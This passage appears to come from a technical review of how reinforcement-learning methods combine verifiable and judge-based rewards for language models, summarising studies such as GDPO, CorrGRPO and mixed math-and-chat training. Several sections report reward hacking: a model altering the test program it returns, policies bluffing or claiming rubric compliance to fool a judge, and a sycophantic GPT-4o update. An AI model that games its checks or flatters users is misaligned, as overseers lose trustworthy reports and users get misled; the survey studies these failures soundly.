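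Separate normalisation is a reasonable fix when the judge's scores are close together because of the scale it uses, but a bad one when they are close because the responses are about equally good. A developer can't tell which is the case from the scores in a single group. Scoring the same responses twice would help, since real differences should appear both times.

### Two verifiable rewards and a drift toward the easier one

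*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, proposes separate normalisation for a different reason, which is that GRPO can give a response the same advantage whether it passes one check or two. For example, with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 if one response passes neither check and the other passes one. (The paper uses a slightly larger version of the standard deviation than the table above.) If the better response passes both checks, the advantages stay the same. Normalising each reward first gives −1.41 and 1.41 in that case. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

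GDPO preserves more distinctions, though not as many as the paper suggests. In one of the paper's examples, three responses score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. With equal weights, the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites and cancel, so the responses get zero advantages rather than the non-zero ones Liu and colleagues describe.

In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the criticism to continuous scores from judging models, which they use to train image captioning. They prove that a response's advantage under GRPO depends only on its total score, so an accurate but clumsy caption can receive the same advantage as a fluent but vague one. This is true, but a developer who adds the scores with equal weights has chosen to let fluency make up for lost accuracy, and the reverse.

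In the first of its experiments, NVIDIA trained small models to call software tools. One reward scored the correctness of the calls from −3 to 3, and another scored their format as 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 30.2% accuracy and 76.3% correct format with GRPO, and 32.8% and 80.7% with GDPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy but 0% correct format. A likely reason is that when the responses to a prompt differ only in format, the division enlarges that difference. Without it, the one-point gap can be outweighed by gaps of up to six points on other prompts.

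The mathematics experiment is more relevant to crowding out. NVIDIA trained three models on 40,000 competition problems for 500 steps. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a response of at most 4,000 tokens earned another. On DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, both GRPO and GDPO brought the length reward nearly to its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered and kept rising with GDPO, but with GRPO it recovered less and began to decline again after about 400 steps.

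A program can count tokens as reliably as it can compare answers, so verifiability can't explain why the policy optimized length first. Length was easier to optimize because a policy can learn to stop sooner without getting any better at mathematics. On a hard problem, stopping sooner may be the only way it can raise its score.

All three models were less accurate on AIME, the hardest of the five benchmarks, after training than before, whichever method NVIDIA used. Accuracy on the other benchmarks mostly held steady or rose. Before training, the models also exceeded the length limit most often on AIME, so the length reward had the most to change there.

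Lowering the weight of the length reward may have little effect until the cut is large. When NVIDIA lowered the weight from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5 on a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of overlong AIME responses moved by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

For GRPO, the formula explains part of this. When the answers to a problem are all wrong or all right, only the length reward differs between responses. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels that reward's weight, so a weight of 0.25 has the same effect as a weight of 1. GDPO applies the weights after normalising, so this can't be the whole explanation there. Perhaps the policy could shorten most responses with little loss of correctness, in which case almost any positive weight would have been enough to make it do so.

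NVIDIA got better results by giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct, a technique called conditioning. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B.

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, any short response rewarded | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, any short response rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, only correct short responses rewarded | 53.3% | 29.2% |
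| GDPO, only correct short responses rewarded | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Conditioning removes the push toward brevity on problems that the policy always gets wrong, because a wrong response cannot earn the length reward. It somewhat reduced compliance with the length limit. Outside AIME, the gains were small, at most 1.9 points with GDPO, and one benchmark showed a slight loss. The weights now worked as intended, with lower length weights steadily producing more long responses.

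Adding a reward doesn't have to reduce performance on the existing ones. In NVIDIA's coding experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model trained using GDPO with rewards for passing tests and for brevity had a pass rate of 65.8% on the CodeContests benchmark, and 13.2% of its programs failed to compile or crashed. Adding a reward for programs that ran without errors cut the error rate to 2.5% and left the pass rate nearly unchanged at 65.6%. Code that crashes can't pass its tests, so the rewards for passing tests and for running without errors mostly favor the same programs.

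### Making one reward depend on another

A training run could also use conditioning to combine a verifier with a judge, counting the judge's score only when the answer is correct. The four explanations then score 0.5, 0.6, 0 and 0. Normalising each reward before adding them gives advantages of about 1.81, 2.17, −1.99 and −1.99. Training no longer encourages a wrong answer, and B's explanation still gets a larger advantage than A's.

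D's explanation, the best of the four, now receives no reward, and the policy learns nothing about explaining from problems it never solves. Conditioning ends the competition between the rewards by making one depend on the other, and in joint training the dependent one would usually be the subjective reward. NVIDIA used the technique to withhold an easy reward until the policy had earned a hard one. A good explanation may be harder to produce than a correct answer, in which case the same reasoning would favour giving the verifier's reward only to responses that are explained well enough.

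Multiplying the scores has a similar effect. Li and colleagues multiplied a quality reward by a measure of how much each response differed from the others, so an unusual but poor response received a low reward. This avoided the need to match the two scales. When they matched the scales and added the scores instead, the results were only slightly worse on AlpacaEval and about the same elsewhere.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) proposes a gentler way to combine a verifier and a reward model that score the same response. The method rescales the reward model's scores separately for correct and incorrect responses, so they stay within the range the verifier allows. Differences in quality still count when every answer is wrong, and D would rank above C. Ye and colleagues used a condition based on length rather than on another measure of quality. A caption earned the reward for good language only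 if it was not much shorter or longer than a reference caption.

A training run can also use the rewards without adding them together. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, rank one response above another only if it does at least as well on every check and better on at least one. In the example, this rule ranks B above A and C, and D above C. It doesn't rank B and D against each other, because the scores don't determine how much explanation quality a correct answer is worth.

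They designed their method for pass-or-fail checks. One of their tests shows that a high average pass rate can hide a check the policy almost always fails. A small policy had to assemble a program that gave the right output for 60 inputs. On one version of the task, when GRPO had reached an average pass rate of 98.07%, the policy still had only a 0.03% chance of handling the input 33 correctly. Rewarding the number of checks passed does little to encourage a policy to fix the last one if it would have to fail others along the way. If a judge gave the scores, the ranking rule would need some protection against noise, because it would count a score 0.001 higher as better.

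### Changing only the size of the update

Two later methods keep the plain sum and change what GRPO divides it by. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) note in *CorrGRPO* that the variance of a total is the sum of the variances and covariances of its parts, so rewards with a large scale dominate it. In their example with three rewards, the largest supplies 91% of the variance, even though the other two are almost perfectly correlated with each other. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations, which don't depend on scale.

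In the four-response example, this gives advantages of 0.52, 0.65, −0.65 and −0.52. The signs and proportions are the same as in the plain sum, so training still discourages the best explanation. CorrGRPO can only change how strongly the whole group counts compared with other prompts.

Hu and colleagues' method still outperformed GRPO and GDPO when they trained coding models with seven rewards, including ones for valid syntax, passing every test and running fast. It raised the share of held-out LeetCode problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved from 14.9% to 24.1%, while GRPO reached 15.8% and GDPO 16.2%. Averaged over four coding benchmarks, the method scored 51.5%, GRPO 47.3% and GDPO 48.9%.

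*DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as giving more weight to rewards that vary more within the group. The method normalises each reward and then multiplies it by its own standard deviation, which undoes the normalisation, so here too the numerator is the plain sum. The example's advantages become 0.70, 0.88, −0.88 and −0.70. The update is smaller when rewards disagree, which may well make training steadier, but a judge whose scores lie close together can still be outweighed.

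Their experiments are also the main evidence against GDPO. They trained two base models on mathematics with rewards for accuracy and length. On the 4-billion-parameter model, GDPO kept 97.8% of responses within the length limit, but average accuracy fell from 25.8% before training to 13.4%. GRPO on the plain sum of the two rewards reached 39.0% accuracy, and DVAO reached 42.2%. The 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with GDPO reaching 14.7% accuracy.

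Separate normalisation can't be the sole cause. Jiang and colleagues also ran a version that normalised each reward separately but left out GDPO's rescaling across the batch, and it reached 38.8% on the smaller model. In NVIDIA's tests, that rescaling prevented failures. The two groups used different models and settings, and each found its own method best, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. In both sets of experiments, though, when training went wrong, the policy learned to favour brevity over correctness.

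### Different prompts in the same batch

When mathematics problems and letters are separate prompts, GRPO normalises each group's scores separately. The judge's narrow range no longer matters, because scores from 0.5 to 0.7 on a letter produce advantages as large as scores of 0 and 1 on a problem. In principle, a batch with equal numbers of problems and letters gives both equal influence, but two things can prevent this.

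If every response to a prompt gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing. This happens often with pass-or-fail checks. If the policy solves a problem 95% of the time, about two in three groups of eight responses will be all correct, and the same share will be all wrong if it solves the problem 5% of the time. A judge that gives fine-grained scores rarely produces an exact tie, so as the policy masters its mathematics problems, the letters should make up a growing share of the prompts that still have an effect. This shifts training away from the verifiable reward, though some of the shift may be toward noise in the judge's scores.

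In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such ties among three kinds of puzzle: Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic), Zebra logic puzzles, and ARC (inferring a rule from examples). ARC prompts produced ties far more often than Zebra prompts and were underrepresented in the updates. Standard methods kept concentrating on Countdown after the policy had become good at it, while the other puzzles lagged. Some methods discard tied prompts and draw replacements, but this fills the batch with prompts from whichever task produces the fewest ties.

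Ramesh and colleagues' method gives more weight to tasks that are doing badly or improving slowly, then keeps sampling until the usable prompts match those weights. On nine versions of the puzzles, it raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 points over GRPO. It also did better than training on the kinds of puzzle one at a time, which made the policy forget earlier kinds. However, emphasizing the worst task more strongly lowered the average. They used only verifiable rewards and leave open how the reweighting would behave without them. With a judge, the method would have to compare a score of 0.6 for letters with 60% accuracy in mathematics, and the two are not obviously equivalent.

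*RAGEN-2* proposes a filter that would cause a different imbalance. The filter keeps the prompts whose rewards vary most, which improved results on the tasks Wang and colleagues studied. But a mathematics problem with half of its answers right has a reward variance of 0.25, while an explanation scored like those in the table has a variance of 0.005. Ranking both kinds of prompt together would therefore discard most of the judged prompts. A developer could avoid this by ranking each kind separately.

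Equal advantages don't guarantee equal updates either, because the gradient also depends on how sensitive a response's probability is to the model's parameters. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, sampled tasks with equal probability and compared the sizes of their gradients. The squared gradient for programming was up to 15 times that for competition mathematics. In a batch of only mathematics, the squared gradient for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that for harder problems, which is equivalent to training on arithmetic with a learning rate 5.7 times as high.

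The tasks with large gradients did not have the most to gain from training, so the imbalance could do harm. Programming had among the smallest gains of the four tasks in its batch, and arithmetic continued to dominate after it had largely stopped improving. When Wu and colleagues sampled more heavily from the tasks with large gradients, the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 62.0% to 60.5% on the varied tasks and from 69.7% to 66.0% on the mathematics ones. Differences in advantages, accuracy and response length did not explain the gap between tasks.

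Every task in that study had a verifiable reward, so the study doesn't show whether letters produce larger or smaller gradients than proofs. A developer could find out by recording gradients separately for each kind of prompt during a mixed run.

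## What experiments with mixed rewards have found

The most direct test of crowding out is the experiment by Yin and colleagues cited earlier. They trained copies of one small model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, and varied only the source of the 5,000 prompts and what scored the responses. In the runs described below, the prompts were competition math problems, chat requests, or an even mix of the two.

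| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Verifier for mathematics, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model for both | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

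The MATH500 column shows the percentage of 500 competition problems that the model solved. The other two columns show how often a judging model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, rated the model's answers above those of an older GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval figure is corrected for length because judges tend to rate long answers higher.

### Mathematics alone did not make conversation worse

The table shows no absolute loss. Training on nothing but mathematics with a verifier raised both conversation scores a long way.

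Some of that rise was probably easy to get. The untrained model had never learned to act as an assistant, and 25.6% of its Arena-Hard answers ran to the limit of 4,096 tokens, compared with 3.2% after mathematics training. Almost any reward would teach a model to answer the question and stop. Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which its developer had already prepared for conversation, and mathematics training with the verifier changed its chat scores little. AlpacaEval rose from 20.8 to 23.3 and Arena-Hard from 26.0 to 27.2. Training on chat prompts with a reward model raised them to 35.1 and 45.9.

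In the eight main runs, only one score fell below the untrained model's, and it was a checkable one. Training on questions from many subjects, with a verifier, lowered accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 43.4% to 38.9%. The drop is about nine questions out of 198, and two runs of another configuration differed from each other by nearly as much, so it may be chance.

Conversation improves less as mathematics takes up more of the training, and more training with verified rewards doesn't seem to make up for it. The mathematics run scored 27.2 on AlpacaEval after five passes through its prompts and only 29.9 after fifteen. General-Reasoner-4B, which another team trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3.

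Much of what looks like an effect of verifiable rewards is an effect of mathematics prompts. When Yin and colleagues kept the mathematics problems but replaced the verifier with the reward model, AlpacaEval rose by only 4.4 points, to 34.3. When they trained on questions from many subjects, the same replacement added 12.7 points. Competition problems leave little room for answering in a better or worse manner, so training on them does little to improve the manner of answers, even with a reward model.

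Chat training also transferred to mathematics. The chat run reached almost the same MATH500 score as the mathematics run, although only 4.4% of its prompts concerned mathematics. This score may overstate how much the chat run's mathematics improved. When Tu and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model from the same family, only the first 80% of each MATH500 problem, it answered 58.2% of them correctly, but it answered none correctly on the newer AIME 2025 exam. This suggests the model had seen many of the older problems before, in which case a reward of any kind might help it recall them. On the AIME exams of 2024 to 2026, the mathematics run scored 14.3% and the chat run 11.7%, so the verifier still seems to help on hard problems.

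### Less practice or interference?

The mixed run with both rewards scored 14.7 points lower on AlpacaEval than the chat run, which had twice as many chat prompts. The mixed run could have scored lower because it had less chat practice or because the mathematics training interfered. A run with the same amount of chat as the mixed run and no mathematics could separate these explanations, and Yin and colleagues have a run close to this.

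Each training step used 1,024 responses, one per prompt. The mixed run took 60 steps with about half of each batch devoted to chat, so it used roughly 30,700 chat responses. A smaller chat-only run, on a pool of about 3,000 prompts, took 30 steps and used 30,720 responses. The mixed run scored 46.5 on AlpacaEval and the chat-only run scored 46.4. This suggests that conversation improved less in the mixed run because the model trained on fewer chat responses, not because the mathematics training interfered.

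That is an inference from two runs that weren't designed to be compared. The mixed run made twice as many updates, and its mathematics half may have helped conversation as much as it harmed it. AlpacaEval scores also change unevenly during training. The full chat run scored 45.1 after ten passes and 61.2 after fifteen, so two runs could match at one point and differ at another.

The two mixed runs in the table differ in what scored the mathematics half. The run that used the verifier there scored 7.5 points lower on AlpacaEval, the same on Arena-Hard, and 2.4 points higher on MATH500. But Yin and colleagues trained the version with one reward model twice, and the other copy scored 80.6 on MATH500 and 14.4% on the AIME exams, against 81.0 and 14.1% with the verifier. So the benefit for mathematics may not be real. The drop on AlpacaEval looks more reliable, since the second copy still scored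 52.5 there, though they trained the version with the verifier only once.

One possible reason for such a loss is that scoring mathematics answers with the reward model gave the policy extra practice at writing responses that reward models score highly. Another is that the rewards were on different scales. In the runs with both rewards, Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's. They used PPO rather than GRPO, with one response per prompt, so no comparison within a group evened out the two scales. The divisor therefore affected how much the chat half counted, and they report no run with a different one, so the 7.5-point loss could come from verification or from dividing by 20.

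### The order of training matters, on one benchmark

Developers can also apply the two rewards one after the other. Yin and colleagues tried this with 5,000 prompts in each stage, so the two-stage runs had twice as much training as the single-stage runs.

| First stage | Second stage | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, reward model | None | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Chat, reward model | Mathematics, verifier | 80.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
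| Chat, reward model | Many subjects, verifier | 79.6 | 60.4 | 78.7 |
| Mathematics, verifier | Chat, reward model | 83.2 | 48.8 | 80.3 |

Training on mathematics after chat lowered the AlpacaEval score by 9 points, the strongest sign of crowding out in the study. Training on questions from many subjects, which also had a verifier, lowered it by less than a point. The narrowness of the mathematics prompts therefore seems to explain the drop better than the kind of reward does.

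The last row counts against the idea that only practice matters. That run had the same 5,000 chat prompts and the same number of chat updates as the run in the top row but finished 12.4 points lower on AlpacaEval, so lost practice can't explain the gap. Something about starting from a mathematics-trained model made the later chat training less effective, at least by this measure. The problem doesn't appear on Arena-Hard, where all four runs finished within two points of each other.

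Yin and colleagues rescored three of their single-reward runs with a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The chat run still won, but its lead over the mathematics run shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0 on AlpacaEval and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard. They did not use the second judge on any mixed or two-stage run, so the losses of 7.5 and 9 points were measured by only one judge on one benchmark.

The models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They answered single requests without reasoning at length first. Each training stage lasted 60 steps, compared with 1,700 for DeepSeek-R1's final stage. The main pattern did hold on the 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 35.6 on AlpacaEval after training on mathematics and 63.6 after training on chat.

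Bhaskar and colleagues offer some support from models that do reason at length before answering. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on roughly equal numbers of chat and mathematics prompts, and both skills improved. They kept only problems that the starting models solved between 20% and 80% of the time, which avoids most of the tied groups that make a mathematics prompt drop out of an update. Chat and mathematics therefore probably influenced training more equally than they would have with a random set of problems.

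### Qualities that the check ignores

In all of these runs, mathematics and conversation were separate prompts. It is easier to see how training on the check could crowd out other qualities when the same response has to pass the check and also be good in some other way.

When repairing a program, a programmer usually wants a small change because it is easy to review. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 22,000 faulty programs, with a reward of 1 when the repaired program passed its tests. The model learned to replace the code with its own, despite instructions not to rewrite everything from scratch. A rewrite that passed the tests received the same reward as a one-line repair, so the reward did not encourage the model to follow that instruction.

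They then added a second model, a discriminator, which learns during training to tell human repairs from the policy's. The new reward multiplied the test result by the discriminator's estimated probability that a person wrote the repair. Training with this reward raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, comparable to training on tests alone, and the edits stayed about as small as human ones. When they used the discriminator without the tests, edits were small but accuracy did not improve.

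In this controlled comparison, a verifiable reward pushed out a quality that users care about, small edits. This was easy to prevent because most repairs could be both correct and small, so the two aims hardly competed once the reward included both. A developer who thought of edit size could have rewarded it directly, since it is easy to count, but a discriminator might also catch qualities nobody thought to list.

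Another of their experiments, on stories, is easy to misread because the run labelled as having a verifiable reward actually trained on a language model's opinion of whether each story was better than a human one. More than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories, and about 30% were overwritten. So a subjective reward narrowed a subjective skill without any program checking the stories.

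In the third experiment, the model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle and return two files, its solution and an unchanged test program. The reward came from running the returned solution against the returned test, so the model could succeed by altering the test. Training on this reward made the model cheat in more than 96% of cases, whatever penalty Damani and colleagues set for moving away from the starting model. Its score rose without any improvement in skill, so the two diverged even though a program was grading the task. With the discriminator, cheating fell to 1% and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, even though a tenth of the demonstrations the discriminator learned from contained cheating.

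How the two rewards were combined mattered here. Adding them instead of multiplying them meant that a cheating response the discriminator had detected still received the reward for passing its own test. On program repair, the choice made little difference.

### How a reward for answers can change style

A reward that looks only at final answers can still affect how a model writes. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, give a simple account of how. Suppose that a policy picks a style and then solves the problem in that style, and let μ be the chance that a solution in that style is right. If training reaches the best policy for a verifiable reward with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, the share of each style changes according to

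new share ∝ old share × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) × μ]

For example, a plain style might get 90% of problems right and a playful one 30%, with each making up half of the responses at the start. With β = 0.5, the factor in brackets is about 6.75 for the plain style and 2.92 for the playful one, so the playful style's share falls from 50% to 30%. With a penalty close to zero, it falls to 25%. If both styles were right equally often, their shares would not change.

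In this model, training with a verifier removes a style to the extent that the style is associated with wrong answers. This fits economists' distinction between substitutes and complements, with correctness in place of effort. The model is idealised, because real policies don't separate style from reasoning, and training doesn't stop exactly at the best policy.

Oh and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics and then measured how well it stayed in character when told to play a role. The role-playing score fell from 3.19 to 3.06. They then repeated the training with a randomly chosen character description before each problem and changed nothing else. This time the role-playing score rose to 3.41, although the verifier still ignored character. Average accuracy on MATH500 was 47.1%, compared with 46.8% in the first run.

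The original decline was small, and the remedy did not change the reward. Training the same starting model to copy written solutions to the same problems did more damage than training it with the verifier, lowering its role-playing score to 2.53. Narrow training material seems to be the common factor, as it was when mathematics training followed chat training in the staged runs.

### Accuracy and engagement

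In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied two aims that a tutor has to balance, getting the mathematics right and keeping the student engaged. They used direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of existing responses and makes the better one in each pair more likely. This trains one model on both aims, but it is not joint reinforcement learning, because the model does not generate new responses as it trains. Their version gives each aim its own output layer on a shared network and averages the two layers at the end.

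They also tried steering a model without training it. The model proposes several continuations at each step of a solution, and a scoring model picks one. The starting scores differ slightly because this method generates text differently.

| Method | Accuracy | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.1 | 50.1 |
| Trained on both aims, one output layer | 72.5 | 71.6 |
| Trained on both aims, two output layers | 72.5 | 87.3 |
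| Before steering | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| Steered by accuracy alone | 76.3 | 47.2 |
| Steered by engagement alone | 70.1 | 71.9 |

Training on both aims raised engagement greatly without reducing accuracy. Steering by accuracy alone lowered engagement, more so in tutoring conversations about programming, where it fell from 33.8 to 26.6. Steering by engagement alone did not reduce accuracy in either setting. Someone worried about measurable objectives would predict this asymmetry, but it disappeared when both aims counted.

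Language models calibrated on human ratings supplied the labels for engagement in mathematics, and a model of the same kind scored the results. A policy could learn to get high scores from such models without engaging anyone, so the 87.3 may overstate how engaging the responses were.

The worst interference that Shen and colleagues found involved no verifiable reward. They pooled pairs of responses on which helpfulness and honesty favoured different responses, and trained a model with one output layer on them. Its helpfulness score fell from 58.0 to 34.0 and its honesty score from 30.4 to 7.3. Two conflicting subjective aims can damage a model far more than accuracy damaged engagement. Separate output layers prevented these drops, with scores of 61.2 for helpfulness and 35.3 for honesty.

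### Learning not to say "I don't know"

The best-supported side effect of training only on a verifier is that models become less likely to decline questions they can't answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) built a set of mathematics problems that lack the information needed to solve them. Ordinary reinforcement learning on solvable problems reduced how often models declined these questions, in some cases by 80% or more. When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, models largely went back to declining, with little loss of accuracy on solvable ones. A program can recognise a refusal about as easily as a number, so developers can fix this problem without having to judge quality.

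Tu and colleagues call such side effects a tax on verifiable rewards, and they also list overconfidence, weaker instruction following and weaker safety. Most of their evidence comes from other people's studies, and they ran no experiments that varied the reward. They did compare published models on factual questions. The ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model left 1,136 questions unanswered, compared with 102 for a version that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning and 103 for a version with reinforcement learning. At 32 billion parameters, the figures were 2,492, 76 and 63, so at both sizes nearly all of the drop was already there after imitation.

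Overconfidence follows the same pattern. Tu and colleagues measured the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. At 14 billion parameters, the gap grew from 0.60 to 0.69 with imitation and was 0.68 with reinforcement learning. Between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, it shrank from 0.50 to 0.32. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the tax is neither inevitable nor unique to verifiable rewards. Judging by their figures, the cause is better described as reasoning training.

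Still, there is a clear reason why a verifier should discourage refusals, and Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when it does. They studied rewards that can check one kind of answer but not another. Suppose a model has to say whether a program contains a bug. If it answers "buggy" and gives an input on which the program fails, a checker can confirm this. No test can confirm "correct". Let "correct" always pay b, and let "buggy" pay r when the example works, which happens with probability p. The attempt is then worth pr on average, so the policy should keep looking for bugs if

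p × r / b > 1

and otherwise learn to call everything correct.

One model found a working example 73.5% of the time when it tried. If a working example and a bluff both earn a reward of 1, the ratio of the expected reward for trying to the reward for bluffing is 0.735, and the model should learn to bluff. To prevent this, the reward for a working example has to be at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff. Across seven settings with models of up to about 4 billion parameters, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in constant bluffing.

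The same rule covers "I don't know", which also earns a fixed reward. Their model for this case got 70% of school mathematics problems right when it answered. If a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.8, the ratio is 0.7/0.8, which is below 1, and the model tends to stop answering. If "I don't know" earns nothing, as in most training on verifiable rewards, any guess with some chance of being right earns more on average, and refusals should disappear.

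In the bug-finding case, the policy drifts toward the answer that nobody can verify, because that answer is certain to be rewarded. Training can favor an unverifiable reward over a verifiable one whenever the verifiable one is hard enough to earn.

Two details complicate the rule. The answer "correct" also earns reward on programs that really are correct, which pushes the policy in the same direction as the reward for bluffing. This push fades once the policy handles those programs reliably, so a run just above the threshold gets worse before it gets better. The value of p can also rise as the policy practises finding bugs, which may lift the policy over the threshold before bluffing takes over.

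Bottman and Oblomkov showed this second effect on logic puzzles. One group of runs used a real checker. The other gave rewards at random, at a rate equal to the model's initial success rate, so the two rewards had the same average value at the start. With the ratio at 0.95, honesty fell in all four runs with the real checker and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. All four runs with random rewards collapsed. Two rewards with the same initial average value can therefore lead to opposite results, depending on whether the model can increase its reward by improving.

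Setting the reward for the checked answer too high also causes errors. With the ratio at 3, the two code models labelled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, and called the rest buggy.

### Instruction following and safety

The evidence on the other items in Tu and colleagues' list is weaker. They cite studies in which models trained for long reasoning follow formats and constraints less faithfully, especially in long answers. They also cite work in which verifiable rewards made models better at following precise instructions, including kinds they had not seen in training. The conflict between these findings is limited, because a program can check an instruction such as "use exactly three paragraphs", and the effect of training depends on whether the developer includes such checks.

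The clearest figures for an absolute loss in instruction following come from training on a preference reward. Bhaskar and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B on chat prompts with a reward model. On IFEval, a benchmark of simple instructions such as avoiding commas, the model's score fell from 56.0 to 36.4, while its scores for conversation rose sharply. The researchers suspect that the reward model does not reliably detect whether a response obeyed such instructions, which a few lines of code could have checked.

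On safety, Tu and colleagues mainly discuss the risks of long written reasoning, which gives attackers more to exploit and can reveal private details from the prompt. These risks come from the length of the reasoning, so a model trained by imitation could have them too. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports experiments in which training on verifiable rewards improved reasoning without weakening safety, and gives a theoretical argument for why this can happen. Tu and colleagues also cite evidence that training for safety can reduce ability in mathematics and coding unless developers stage it carefully.

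### What commercial developers do

Developers of large models rarely publish the comparison runs that would settle the question, but their training choices offer some evidence. In DeepSeek-R1's training, the preference reward came last. The small-scale results above give some support for that order, since training on mathematics and then chat produced the best MATH500 score of any run and one of the best on Arena-Hard. DeepSeek chose the order for a different reason, to guard against reward hacking. It later used separate specialists, which avoids the question of order.

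Comparing finished models from different companies adds little evidence. Oh and colleagues asked a judge which of two models sounded more like a young child when both were told to solve problems as a young child would. Llama-3.1-8B, whose training included no verifiable rewards, won 50.2% of the comparisons, and Qwen3-32B, whose training did, won 33.0%. But the two models also differ in size and training data. The researchers treat the result as a reason to run controlled experiments, which found the much smaller effect described earlier.

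The best-known case of one reward weakening another in a commercial product involved user ratings rather than a verifier. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the main reward signal that had been holding the flattery in check. A thumbs-up is easy to count and easy to earn with an agreeable answer, but no program can check whether the user was right to give it.

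## When a subjective quality is turned into a checklist

A common remedy for vague rewards such as the thumbs-up is to break the desired quality into items that a judging model can check one at a time, in the hope of making it almost as checkable as a maths answer. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) specifies that each item should be objective and cover a single aspect of quality, partly because rewarding bad responses tends to do more harm in reinforcement learning than failing to reward good ones. But some items are easier to satisfy and check than others, so training can still drift toward the more measurable ones.

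Mahmoud and colleagues write the rubric reward as

R = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / (total weight of all criteria)

In the earlier rubric for chest pain, telling the person to call an ambulance has 1.0 of the total weight of 2.9. A response that meets every other criterion but leaves this out scores 1.9 out of 2.9, or 0.66. A response that only tells the person to call an ambulance at once also scores 0.66, because it gets another 0.9 for not advising the person to wait.

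### Satisfying the judge without meeting the criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, twice on 12,519 medical prompts and twice on 19,806 science prompts. Within each subject, the two runs differed only in the judge that supplied the reward. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose grades did not affect training, graded the same responses as the judges on the same rubrics. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both.

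Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate in medicine under the weak judge also rose by about 25 points.

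Part of that rise could occur even if the policy gets no better at fooling the judge, because once it has met the criteria it can really meet, fewer of its new credits will be genuine. But the panel's score levelled off while the training score kept climbing, and this is the medical run that lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench.

The researchers sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit into three groups of about equal size: the response met only part of a criterion that had several parts, the judge credited something the response never stated, or the judge accepted a statement that was merely on the right topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder exploit, in which a policy's responses increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric, even when the requested derivation was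 missing. After 600 steps, all eight responses got full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric score no longer distinguished between responses to those prompts.

### A warning signal that needs no judge

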